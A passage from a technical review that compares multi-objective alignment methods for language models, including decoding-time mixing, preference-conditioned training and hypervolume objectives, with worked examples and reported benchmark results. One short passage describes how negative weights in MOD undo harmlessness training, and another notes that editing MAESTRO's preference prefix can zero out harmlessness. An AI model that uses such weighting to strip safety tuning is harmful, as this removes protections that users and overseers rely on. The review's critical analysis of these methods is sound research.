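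The formula is exact for complete responses. To generate text, MOD applies it one token at a time and takes the token with the highest combined probability. This is an approximation, because the exact probability of a token also depends on how much the specialists agree about what should follow it, and MOD leaves this factor out.

Suppose both specialists begin with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Well" 40% of the time. After "Yes", one specialist gives instructions with probability 0.9 and a warning with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. After "Well", both always give the same answer. With equal weights, each "Yes" response has a combined score of √(0.54 × 0.06) = 0.18, and the "Well" response has 0.40. The "Well" response is the best compromise, but MOD picks "Yes" because it is the more likely first word, at 0.6 versus 0.4.

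Imperfect specialists add a further error. If each specialist's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal specialist's, the complete-response policy loses at most 2βL on the penalised objective. This bound follows from the proof of the closed-form optimum in the first section, and it is tighter than the one Shi and colleagues give when β is below 1. L applies to whole responses, so errors of 0.01 per token could add up to 3 over 300 tokens. Neither bound covers the token-by-token shortcut.

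Shi and colleagues tested MOD with specialists built on LLaMA-2-7B. They report that on Reddit summaries, MOD's front generally lay above those of Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. On the assistant task, MOD beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of rewards but fell behind MORLHF on harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on three objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's.

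MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, above the coding model's 41.7. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone. MOD's derivation does not apply to models with different base policies, such as these.

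The weights can also be negative, so anyone who can combine the predictions of a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model can reverse the effect of safety training. With a weight of 5 on the helpfulness model and −4 on the harmlessness model, average harmlessness fell from −8.26 to −14.88 while helpfulness hardly changed.

### Weights chosen against the worst case

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) introduces RMOD, a method for developers who don't know which weights to ask for but want no objective to fall too low. RMOD keeps one frozen base policy and adds a value function for each objective. Each value function predicts the final reward if the base policy finishes a partly written response.

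At each step the base policy proposes K blocks of several tokens, and the value functions score them. RMOD then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

max over π, min over w of [ Σ wᵢVᵢ(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Vᵢ(π) is the average value for objective i when π picks the next block. The expression is concave in π and linear in w, so we can swap the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed w, the best policy has the usual closed form. Substituting it leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

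w★ = the w that minimises log( average over blocks z from π₀ of exp(Σ wᵢVᵢ(z)/β) )

Each objective has only one unknown, so a few gradient steps on the K sampled blocks give an approximate answer. RMOD then appends the block with the highest weighted sum and repeats the process.

The exact solution chooses blocks at random and protects the lowest average value across those choices. Always taking the block with the highest weighted sum can lose that protection. Suppose the base policy proposes three equally likely blocks with the values from the previous section's example, (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). No weighted sum selects the balanced block, so RMOD appends one of the lopsided ones. Later blocks may restore the balance because RMOD recomputes the weights each time, but ranking blocks by their lowest value would have picked the balanced block immediately.

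When the published algorithm estimates w★, it also multiplies each sampled block's term by the block's probability under the base policy. Sampling already accounts for that probability, so the most likely blocks get too much influence. Despite these approximations, Son and colleagues report that RMOD achieves better worst-case rewards and win rates than their baselines on datasets with up to ten objectives. Hypervolume would be a poor way to judge RMOD because it aims for one robust point on the front.

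### Costs and later comparisons

For M objectives and N preference vectors, with N usually much larger than M, the methods need the following:

| Method | Training | In memory at use | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | N policies | 1 policy | 1 pass |
| MODPO | N policies, M − 1 reward models | 1 policy | 1 pass |
| Rewarded Soups | M policies | 1 merged policy | 1 pass |
| Bone Soups | M policies, plus trial runs | 1 merged policy | 1 pass |
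| *MAP* | none beyond the models it merges | 1 merged policy | 1 pass |
| MOD | M policies | M policies | M passes |
| RMOD | M value functions | base policy, M value functions | K candidates, plus scoring |

A merged policy serves one preference vector at a time, so users with different preferences need different merges. MOD can store its specialists as small adapters on a shared base model. This saves memory, but MOD still has to run a pass through each specialist.

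By 2025 the older methods had become baselines. Xie and colleagues compared hypervolume on LLaMA-2-7B, and included RiC, which puts target rewards in the prompt:

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| RiC | 0.45 | 0.66 | **1.23** |
| Bone Soups | **1.24** | **1.24** | 1.12 |

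MOD and Rewarded Soups are practically tied, which weakens the evidence for the clear MOD advantage that Shi and colleagues found on the same kind of assistant task. A 2026 comparison by Lee and colleagues gives some independent support for the lead of Bone Soups. On humour and helpfulness, Bone Soups did better than Rewarded Soups and roughly matched Lee and colleagues' own method, although its results were sensitive to b. Training two specialists in that comparison took about 19 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the time for the eleven MORLHF runs. The comparison did not include MOD or RMOD.

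Xie and colleagues also report that Bone Soups beat MORLHF on some question-answering trade-offs. The hypervolumes are hard to compare because MORLHF's fronts had only two or three points, while those of Bone Soups had nine to eleven. No merged model can beat perfectly trained MORLHF on the penalised objective, which MORLHF maximises by definition. If a merged model earns higher rewards, either the MORLHF runs did not reach their optimum or the merged model moved further from the base policy. Matching MORLHF in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached the true front.

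## How can a single model be trained to cover the front?

Merging and decoding methods never train on the trade-offs between their specialists. A preference-conditioned model does. For each training prompt, developers draw a preference vector w at random, give it to the model along with the prompt, and reward the response using the weights in w. If J_w(θ) is the average weighted reward that a network with parameters θ earns when it receives w, training maximises

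average of J_w(θ) over w drawn from p

where p is the distribution that supplies the preference vectors. Afterwards the developer stores one model, and users choose w when they ask a question. The idea predates language models. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 2011 reinforcement learning method that took the weights as an input. Methods for language models differ mainly in where the preference enters.

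### Target rewards in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which Rui Yang, Xiaoman Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model by fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Reward models score every response in a dataset, and RiC writes the scores into the prompts before fine-tuning the model on the responses. *ParetoHqD*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a request for bomb-making instructions, marked "harmless: 5, helpful: -3" and paired with a refusal. The model learns which responses go with which scores, so a developer can later put the scores they want in the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, RiC fine-tunes for 20,000 steps on existing data. It then generates 20,000 new responses per round, filters them with a threshold at the 70th percentile of each reward, and trains for 4,000 more steps.

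Users state preferences rather than scores, so RiC also needs a rule for converting preferences into target scores. With M objectives, any objective with a weight above 1/M gets its highest score in the dataset as its target, and only objectives with smaller weights get lower targets. Weights of 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness therefore set the targets to the top harmlessness score and a reduced helpfulness score. Different preference vectors still give different targets, so Gu and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue in their 2025 preprint that this rule makes RiC unable in theory to trade objectives off. A more serious difficulty is that the data may contain no response with the top score on one objective and a high score on the other, in which case the model has to extrapolate.

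ParetoHqD treats a preference as a direction. Suppose we rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset. For weights of (0.7, 0.3) on harmlessness and helpfulness, the method draws a line from the ideal point (1, 1) through (0.7, 0.3) and looks for training responses near it. A response at (0.85, 0.65) lies on the line. Its weighted sum is 0.79, but responses at (1, 0.3) and (0.7, 1) have the same sum, so choosing data by weighted sums would mix three different trade-offs. With two objectives, the weighted shortfalls from the ideal point are equal to each other at every point on the line, so the point where the line meets the front is the one Tchebycheff scalarization would choose.

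To find good data, ParetoHqD collects the undominated responses, sets them aside, and repeats this with the rest until it has enough. It needs 550 responses for eleven preference vectors. For each vector, it fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the 100 responses closest to that vector's line. Each copy trains for 200 steps of eight examples, which is about sixteen passes through its data. To reduce overfitting, ParetoHqD then has three of the copies answer 10,000 more prompts and trains each of the eleven copies again on 50 of the best answers.

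Gu and colleagues report the following results for the harmlessness and helpfulness of an assistant. They count a response as collapsed if it has fewer than five words or repeats a short phrase more than three times.

| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF (5 policies) | 0.378 | 35% | 2,273 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.361 | 31% | 924 |
| MOD | 0.355 | 50% | 924 |
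| MODPO (5 policies) | 0.507 | 14% | 514 |
| RiC | 0.633 | 42% | 132 |
| ParetoHqD | **0.753** | **7%** | **56** |

Gu and colleagues blame weighted sums for the collapsed responses, but their ablation suggests that most of the improvement comes from using a small, high-quality training set. When they chose 100 examples by weighted sum and trained for one stage, 6.7% of responses collapsed, compared with 6.1% when they chose by direction. Choosing by direction helps more with coverage. On a subset of the data built to have a dent in its front, choosing by weighted sum yielded no training examples from inside the dent.

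The baselines also look weak. Five MORLHF runs took about 455 GPU-hours each, compared with nine GPU-hours in Lee and colleagues' experiments, and still produced broken text a third of the time. RiC comes second here, but in Lee and colleagues' comparison it had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on harmlessness and helpfulness.

ParetoHqD also selects its data by comparing responses to different prompts, which is a problem. A recipe can be both helpful and harmless, while no answer to a request for bomb-making instructions can score well on both. The undominated responses may therefore come mostly from prompts on which the objectives don't conflict. The Bradley-Terry fit also leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each prompt, so comparing scores across prompts has no clear meaning.

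ParetoHqD produces a separate model for each preference vector, so it isn't a single-model method. Gu and colleagues list the storage this requires as a limitation.

### Preferences in the network's weights

In Panacea, Zhong and colleagues build the preference vector into every layer. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction to it. In Panacea the corrected matrix is

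W(w) = W₀ + Σⱼ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ + s Σᵢ wᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

Each product of two vectors, such as uⱼvⱼᵀ, is a simple pattern of change to the matrix, and the number in front of it sets its strength. Training fits all the patterns and eight strengths σⱼ that apply to every user. The remaining patterns, one per objective, get their strengths from the preference vector. Training also fits the scale s separately for each matrix, because the general strengths are often between 0.00001 and 0.01 while preference weights can be as large as 1. Fixed scales gave significantly worse fronts.

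The formula is linear in w and the weights sum to one, so the matrix for equal weights is the average of the two matrices for the extreme preferences. Panacea therefore moves along a straight line in parameter space, as Rewarded Soups does. Rewarded Soups trains each end of the line for its own reward, while Panacea trains both ends so that the points between them also do well.

In the two-parameter example from the previous section, Rewarded Soups with coefficients equal to the preference vector falls short of the best weighted sum by 0.51 on average over all preference vectors. Choosing the line to minimise that average reduces the shortfall to 0.05. At equal weights, this line scores −2.65, compared with −3.50 for Rewarded Soups and −2.60 for the exact optimum. But with all the weight on the first reward, it scores −0.53, where a specialist would score 0. Zhong and colleagues sample the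 extreme preferences more often during training, which should reduce this gap.

In RLHF experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915 on one base model and 840 on another, compared with 517 and 519 for Rewarded Soups. With DPO, where the scores were accuracies at predicting people's choices, Panacea's lead was much smaller, at 0.322 to 0.319 and 0.337 to 0.318. Training Panacea with Tchebycheff scalarization instead of weighted sums gave slightly lower hypervolumes of 0.317 and 0.334.

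Zhong and colleagues also tested ten styles at once, including humorous, formal and sycophantic, and reported a hypervolume of 0.12 against 0.01. With ten objectives, this twelvefold difference could come from scores only about 28% further from the reference point on each objective, though they describe it as an order of magnitude better. The scores measured how well a model predicted sample answers written in each style, so they don't show how people would judge its own answers.

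*HyperDPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, starts from a hypernetwork, here a network that takes the objective weights w as an extra input. They draw w at random, multiply each objective's DPO loss by its weight, and add the results. An extra penalty pushes the losses towards proportions set by w, which might let training reach points in a dent in the front. For language models, they apply w as a mask on learned vectors placed in front of the prompt, so the architecture stays the same.

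HyperDPO also lets developers change the KL coefficient β after training. The optimal policy's log-probability is log π₀ + r/β plus a constant, where π₀ is the base policy and r is the reward, so doubling β is equivalent to averaging the log-probabilities of the base policy and the trained model. This is exact only if training reached the optimum.

HyperDPO and the DPO version of Panacea add DPO losses, which is not equivalent to adding rewards. Suppose a full answer scores three points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and two points lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, the weighted reward gap is 0.5. But the two sets of annotators prefer the full answer 95% and 12% of the time, and the summed loss is lowest when the model matches their average of 54%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.14. These methods therefore average annotators' preference rates instead of rewards,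 so a given preference vector represents a different trade-off than it does in RLHF.

Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues, keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them according to w. According to Lee and colleagues, Wang's team found that a model that reads preferences from the prompt is particularly sensitive to how preferences are sampled during training, and follows them better when the sampling distribution is narrower.

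### Preferences in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model the weights is to write them in the prompt as text. MO-ODPO (Gupta et al., 2025) does this, then generates two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as the winner, and applies DPO. The loss uses the rewards only through this label. If one response scores (3, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness and the other scores (0, 2), the label switches at a helpfulness weight of 0.4, so the model can learn to respond to the weights. If the responses score (3, 1) and (2, 0.5), the first wins under every weighting, and the pair doesn't train the model to respond differently to different weights. MO-ODPO therefore depends on a starting model that already produces varied trade-offs.

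Lee and colleagues trained MO-ODPO with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, but its fronts stayed collapsed through four epochs. They attribute this to their own setup, since Gupta and colleagues reported a spread-out front after fine-tuning all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

MO-ODPO draws its preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over weights that sum to one. It has one positive parameter αᵢ per objective, and the average weight on objective i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters. With two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely. With (5, 5), 96% of the weights on each objective fall between 0.2 and 0.8. With (0.5, 0.5), 41% fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with parameters of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

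Lee and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on the sampling distribution. Sampling near the centre, with (5, 5), was enough for a good front on harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front for humour and helpfulness collapse. Sampling near the ends, with (0.5, 0.5), restored that front. A developer would have to find the right distribution for each pair of objectives by trial and error, and it might change as the model improves.

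### MAESTRO and its adversary

MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' 2026 method, adjusts the distribution during training. Each prompt opens with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective, so anyone who can edit that line can also set harmlessness to zero. Training aims for

max over θ, min over α, of the average of J_w(θ) for w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

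The minimum represents an adversary that looks for the preferences on which the model gets the least reward. Lee and colleagues justify taking the minimum with a lemma. Suppose 10% of preference vectors are hard. One policy gets a reward of 1.1 on the easy ones and 0.4 on the hard ones, while another gets 1.0 and 0.5. The first policy has the higher average, 1.03 to 0.95, but the second does better in the worst case, 0.5 to 0.4.

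Without the Dirichlet distribution, the adversary would always pick the worst preference vector, and training would shift abruptly whenever a different vector became the worst. Lee and colleagues keep each αᵢ between 0.001 and 100 so that the distribution always has some spread.

Each training iteration has two parts. In the first, the adversary samples eight preference vectors and prompts, and the model answers them. The adversary then updates its parameters:

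gᵢ = average of (R − b) × (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ)
αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp(−ηgᵢ)

R is the weighted score of a response, b is the average R in the batch, and the expected value of log wᵢ is computed under the current distribution. The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives. If responses score below average when wᵢ is high, gᵢ is negative, so αᵢ grows and training includes more preferences with high wᵢ.

For example, suppose α starts at (1, 1) and the batch contains two samples. The sample with weights (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.4, and the one with weights (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.6. Then g = (−0.11, 0.11), and α becomes about (1.011, 0.989). Each step is small, but the 30,000 BeaverTails prompts give about 470 steps.

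In the second part, the model answers 64 prompts with preferences drawn from the updated distribution. MAESTRO then trains the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the weighted sum of raw rewards.

For each objective, the adversary compares a response's reward with those of the other seven responses, converts the differences to numbers between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and averages them. It uses these averages instead of raw rewards, so it doesn't need each reward's range. Using them also means the updates don't follow the exact gradient of the max-min objective, and Lee and colleagues describe the adversary as a heuristic. When they instead rescaled the rewards by their known ranges, the fronts hardly changed.

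A preference can have a low weighted reward even when training hasn't neglected it. In the two-response example from the first section, a full answer scores (3, 0) and a refusal (0, 2). Without a KL penalty, the best achievable weighted sum is the larger of 3w and 2(1 − w), where w is the weight on helpfulness. This is lowest at w = 0.4, where even a perfect model gets a reward of only 1.2. An adversary would keep selecting that weight for training after the model had nothing left to learn there. Lee and colleagues report that returns on BeaverTails were far higher at the two extremes than near the centre, so the adversary concentrated on preferences in between. A better target would be the gap between the model's reward and the best achievable reward, but measuring this would require a separate policy for each preference.

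### How well MAESTRO does

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on BeaverTails with LLaMA-2-7B. The GPU-hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | at least 18.78 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 20.37 |
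| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **8.87** | **8.95** |

MAESTRO also scored higher on its worst-off preference, with 0.76 against 0.41 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness. It kept its lead there when the researchers rescored the answers with other reward models. The 8.95 GPU-hours are close to what a single MORLHF run takes.

On the Reddit summaries discussed earlier, MAESTRO only ties with Bone Soups on hypervolume and does not come first on any of the other three measures. Lee and colleagues explain that the adversary has little to exploit when the objectives barely conflict.

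Lee and colleagues describe MAESTRO and Bone Soups as comparable on humour and helpfulness, but MAESTRO is 27% ahead in their table. They also left out the extrapolation step that Bone Soups normally applies after merging, because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. Panacea's results depend on the setup. It beat Rewarded Soups by 77% in one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments but lost to it by 12% in Lee and colleagues' reimplementation.

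In an ablation of the adversary, Lee and colleagues trained the same model with three fixed distributions instead, using parameters of 0.5, 1 and 5. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives, with a modest gain for harmlessness and helpfulness and a large one for humour and helpfulness. This is the best evidence that adaptive sampling helps, though trying more fixed distributions might close some of the gap.

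The model also seems to learn to read the prefix in a way that carries over to other objectives. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness traced most of a front for humour and helpfulness when the researchers changed only the prefix. Its results spanned a range four to five times as wide as prompting the starting model achieved. Both pairs include helpfulness, so humour was the only new objective.

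### Steering a frozen model

PARM (2025) and UniARM (2026) leave the language model unchanged and put the preference vector into a separate reward model that guides each token. Ordinary reward models score only finished responses. These methods use an autoregressive reward model, which is itself a language model and whose log-probability for a response serves as the reward. The reward is then a sum with one term per token, and the closed-form optimum suggests the rule

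probability of the next token ∝ π₀(token) × p_w(token)^(1/β)

where p_w is the reward model's prediction for preference vector w.

Suppose the base policy begins with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. If the reward model, given a high weight on harmlessness, assigns them probabilities of 20% and 80%, then with β = 1 the combined policy begins with "Sorry" 73% of the time. If a high weight on helpfulness changes those probabilities to 70% and 30%, the combined policy begins with "Sure" 78% of the time.

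PARM replaces one reward model per objective with a single model that takes w as input through a low-rank adapter, and UniARM shares more parameters between objectives. Unlike MOD, these methods need only two passes per token, one through the language model and one through the reward model, however many objectives there are. A small reward model can guide a much larger language model if the two share a tokenizer. As in MOD, choosing tokens one at a time only approximates the best policy for whole responses.

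### Can one network serve every preference?

The coverage guarantees for Panacea and MAESTRO rest on the same assumption. Let V(w) be the highest weighted reward the network could earn for w if its parameters served that preference alone. The assumption is that one setting of the parameters, θ★, satisfies

J_w(θ★) ≥ V(w) − ε for every w

for some small ε. The theorem that Panacea recovers the whole front, discussed in the section on weighted sums, requires ε = 0.

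Lee and colleagues prove that if such a θ★ exists, it comes within ε of the best possible max-min value. They also prove that, for each w with positive weights, it gives a policy within ε of the highest weighted sum the network can reach. This second result, about coverage, essentially restates the assumption. The proposition doesn't show that MAESTRO finds θ★. Lee and colleagues also note that a policy can be optimal in the max-min sense without being Pareto-optimal for every preference.

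The two-response example shows how large that gap can be. A model that ignores the preference vector and gives the full answer 40% of the time has a reward vector of (1.2, 1.2), so it earns 1.2 under every weighting. No model can guarantee more, since 1.2 is the best achievable at a helpfulness weight of 0.4. This model therefore solves the worst-case problem while covering only one point of the front. Under the spread enforced by Lee and colleagues' limits on α, a model that follows preferences perfectly would score about 1.27 and this one would still score 1.20, so the objective only weakly rewards responding to preferences. In practice, MAESTRO also rewards each response using the weights sampled for it, which pushes the model towards a different answer for each preference. The coverage probably comes from this step, and the adversary determines which preferences it is applied to most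 often.

Lee and colleagues point out that if ε were zero, θ★ would be optimal under any fixed distribution, so the choice of distribution would hardly matter as long as training found θ★. The adversary is therefore useful only when ε is not zero or training stops short of θ★, and its success in the ablation is evidence that at least one of these happens.

The assumption is still plausible as a claim about what a network could represent. With a KL penalty, the best policy has a closed form that changes smoothly with the weights. A network that could predict each reward for every possible continuation would only need to add the predictions in the requested proportions. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few low-rank adapters can hold these predictions and whether training finds them.

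Comparisons with MORLHF provide the most direct evidence. Zhong and colleagues trained eleven separate policies on LLaMA-1 and found that Panacea produced a better front. They suggest that learning about one objective helped with the other. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded MORLHF, but they show this only in plots, and their hypervolume table omits MORLHF. As with the merged models in the previous section, beating MORLHF suggests that the separate runs had not reached their best. Lee and colleagues note that the largest gap between a shared model and the separate policies gives only a lower bound on ε, so a gap of zero doesn't show that ε is small.

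Some results, however, suggest that a single model may not fully respond to w. A model that ignored w completely would in effect train on the average weights. With two objectives, each reward would then count half as much against the KL penalty as it does for a specialist, and halving the penalty would compensate. When Lee and colleagues halved the penalty on HH-RLHF, the dialogue data from Bai and colleagues, MAESTRO's fronts improved. They take this as a sign that their model did not fully respond to preferences within its training budget. But those runs also allowed the model to move further from the base policy, which could explain part of the gain.

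A stronger test would be to continue training a copy of the finished shared model on a single preference vector. If the weighted reward on new prompts rose by 0.3, ε would be at least about 0.3 for the shared model. Repeating this for several vectors would show which preferences the shared model serves badly, without relying on separate runs that may have stopped too early.

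## What happens when hypervolume becomes the training signal?

Most methods so far train on weighted sums of rewards, and researchers compute hypervolume afterwards to compare results. Since late 2024, a few groups have used hypervolume in training. Hypervolume describes a set of points, so each group had to decide which set to measure, and that choice largely determines what the model can learn from the signal. Mukherjee and colleagues measure several policies that they train together. Lu and colleagues measure the successive checkpoints of a single training run. Two other methods measure the answers a model gives to a single prompt.

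### HaM: training several policies together

Mukherjee and colleagues call their 2024 method HaM, for hypervolume maximization. It starts from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, which reward models have scored from 0 to 1 on each objective. For a policy with parameters θ and an objective j, HaM computes a reward-weighted log-likelihood:

Lⱼ(θ) = average over the data of rⱼ(x, y) × log p(y | x; θ)

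Ordinary fine-tuning maximises the same average without the reward. With it, a response that scores 0.9 for harmlessness counts three times as much as one that scores 0.3. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so HaM converts the result to a value between 0 and 1:

vⱼ(θ) = max{ 1 + Lⱼ(θ)/z, 0 }

The developer chooses z, a positive number. Each policy now has one value per objective, and HaM adjusts K policies at once to maximise the hypervolume of their K points, measured from the origin. It uses the inclusion-exclusion formula, which for two policies and two objectives is

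v₁(θ₁)v₂(θ₁) + v₁(θ₂)v₂(θ₂) − min[v₁(θ₁), v₁(θ₂)] × min[v₂(θ₁), v₂(θ₂)]

The formula subtracts the overlap between the two policies' rectangles, which rewards the policies for making different trade-offs. Training each policy separately on its own weighted sum doesn't reward this difference. Two randomly drawn preference vectors may be similar, and even different vectors can lead to similar policies.

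Storing K separate language models would take K times the memory, so HaM's policies share one network and differ only in their output heads. A head is a matrix that turns the network's summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. OPT-6.7B, the larger of the two models tested, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and summarises the text in 4,096 numbers, so each head has about 200 million parameters, or 3% of the model. HaM trains the heads together with a LoRA adapter on the shared network.

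Afterwards, someone compares the heads' answers and picks a head. In one example, a user who wants Kim Kardashian to be the mother of their child asks how to reach her. The more helpful head outputs an offer to try, while the more harmless head outputs a question about how long the user has been thinking about this.

### Likelihoods instead of rewards

HaM maximises the hypervolume of likelihoods on existing responses, not the hypervolume of the rewards that its own responses earn. The two can differ even if training is perfect. Suppose half of the dataset's responses to a prompt are full answers and half are refusals. A full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. The policy with the highest helpfulness-weighted likelihood gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency times its helpfulness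 score, so it gives the full answer 75% of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.75, while a policy that always gave the full answer would score 0.9.

By the same calculation, the best policy for harmlessness gives the full answer 25% of the time. So even with perfect optimisation, HaM's front runs only from 25% to 75%. This is the middle half of the front that users care about, since every mixture from 0% to 100% is Pareto-optimal in average reward.

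In some experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues add two rounds of online training, each with 500 more prompts and generated responses that score highly on at least one objective. These rounds add better examples to the data, but the model still learns from likelihoods.

The choice of z also fixes the reference point, since vⱼ reaches zero when Lⱼ = −z. If three policies in the two-response example give the full answer 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, the middle policy contributes 16% of the total hypervolume with z = 1 but less than 0.001% with z = 100, because a distant reference point favours specialists. Real responses need a large z, because a z that is too small sets low values to zero, where they have no gradient. A 100-token response has a log-probability of −100 if each token contributes −1. HaM uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient. This should offset part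 of the problem for the separate heads, but not for the shared network.

### What the theory guarantees

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that their training objective equals the hypervolume of the K points, and cite an earlier proof that hypervolume is monotone and submodular. From this they conclude that "greedy algorithms, such as gradient ascent and Adam", should work well. That doesn't follow, because the 63% guarantee described earlier doesn't cover gradient steps.

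Gradient ascent on hypervolume can fail when one head dominates another. Suppose one head is at (0.6, 0.6) and another is at (0.5, 0.5). Small movements of the second head don't change the hypervolume, so its gradient is zero. Moving it to (0.2, 0.9) would add 0.06 to the hypervolume. A greedy method would choose that point if it were among the candidates, but gradient ascent on the second head's own parameters would leave the head where it is. Changes to the shared network might happen to move it out of the rectangle the first head dominates.

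The paper's main theorem concerns mini-batches. Computing the likelihoods on the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so HaM estimates them from a batch of B examples. The theorem states that with J objectives, K policies and probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in hypervolume is at most

JK √( log(JK/δ) / (2B) )

With two objectives, five policies, 95% probability and the paper's batch size of 8, this bound is about 5.8. Hypervolume cannot exceed 1 here, so the bound holds trivially. It falls below 1 only with batches of more than 265 examples, and guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires batches of about 26,500. The proof also uses a one-sided probability bound for an error that can go in either direction. Correcting this raises the original bound to 6.1 and the batch size needed for an error below 0.1 to about 30,000.

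These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are probably far smaller. If the normalised values of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over eight of them is typically off by about 0.035. Mini-batches also bias the hypervolume estimate, because hypervolume multiplies averages and takes minimums. For one policy with the same standard deviation, the bias would be about 0.001 at most, too small to matter much. A weighted sum avoids this bias because it is linear, so batch errors cancel out on average over many steps. The theorem covers only the accuracy of the estimate at one setting of the parameters, so it does not show that training reaches a good set of policies.

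### How HaM performed

Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with two baselines, RiC and a set of models, each trained on a weighted sum of the same likelihoods. They used five heads and two sizes of OPT, an older open model family, and judged the methods by whether one method's plotted front dominated another's. The table lists the baselines that HaM dominated.

| Objectives | OPT-350M | OPT-6.7B | OPT-350M with online rounds |
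|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | both | weighted sums | neither |
| Harmless, humorous | both | both | both |
| Faithful, free of hallucination | RiC | RiC | weighted sums |
| Harmless, helpful, humorous | both | neither | both |

HaM dominated both baselines in six of the twelve plots, one baseline in four, and neither in two. In the three-objective task, the baselines used ten preference vectors while HaM used its default of five heads, which should have helped the baselines. But when the researchers averaged the rewards along the three-objective fronts, HaM's averages were only comparable to those of the weighted sums or slightly better.

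Each plotted point is the score of one policy on one cluster of similar prompts, which makes dominance hard to interpret. Suppose methods A and B each have one policy, and the test has an easy and a hard cluster of equal size:

| Method | Easy cluster | Hard cluster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.20, 0.20) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| B | (0.85, 0.85) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.675, 0.675) |

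B's front is the single point (0.85, 0.85), which A's point on the easy cluster dominates. The plot would therefore show A dominating B, although B is much better on average. A single policy can also appear to offer a choice of trade-offs because it is more helpful on some prompts and more harmless on others. All the clusters together contain only 200 prompts, so each point is a noisy average. For the same reasons, it is hard to say how much users would gain from more heads. The front from eight heads dominated the front from four, but eight heads also gave twice as many points to choose from.

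Two further comparisons would help show whether hypervolume was responsible for HaM's results. The first is with five heads trained on five fixed weighted sums. The weighted-sum baseline used five separate models, while HaM trained five heads on a shared network, so this comparison would separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. The second is with Rewarded Soups, MORLHF and MODPO, which the researchers left out on the grounds that RiC had already beaten them. In the later comparisons by Xie and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, however, RiC did worse than Rewarded Soups on the dialogue tasks.

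### One factor for every reward

Lu and colleagues use hypervolume to adjust ordinary reinforcement learning. They train Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three yes-or-no rewards. Accuracy requires the right final answer, conciseness compares the response's length with the average of earlier responses, and clarity requires explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". The developer fixes a preference vector over the three rewards.

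After each training step, the method scores the new checkpoint on validation problems and computes its hypervolume contribution, ΔHV, to the undominated checkpoints found so far. In the next step, it multiplies every response's weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

Tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the factor is 0.5 when the checkpoint contributes nothing and approaches 2 when it contributes a lot. If average rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the origin, the factor would usually stay near 0.5. For example, a checkpoint that raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82, with conciseness at 0.5 and clarity at 0.9, contributes 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009, which gives a factor of about 0.51.

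The same factor multiplies all three rewards, so the balance between the objectives never changes, even though Lu and colleagues present the method as dynamic reward weighting. The factor also doesn't show which responses improved the checkpoint. It can only make the next update stronger or weaker, and with some training algorithms it may have no effect.

### Why the factor can cancel

One of the algorithms tested is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i, with reward Rᵢ, the advantage

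Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

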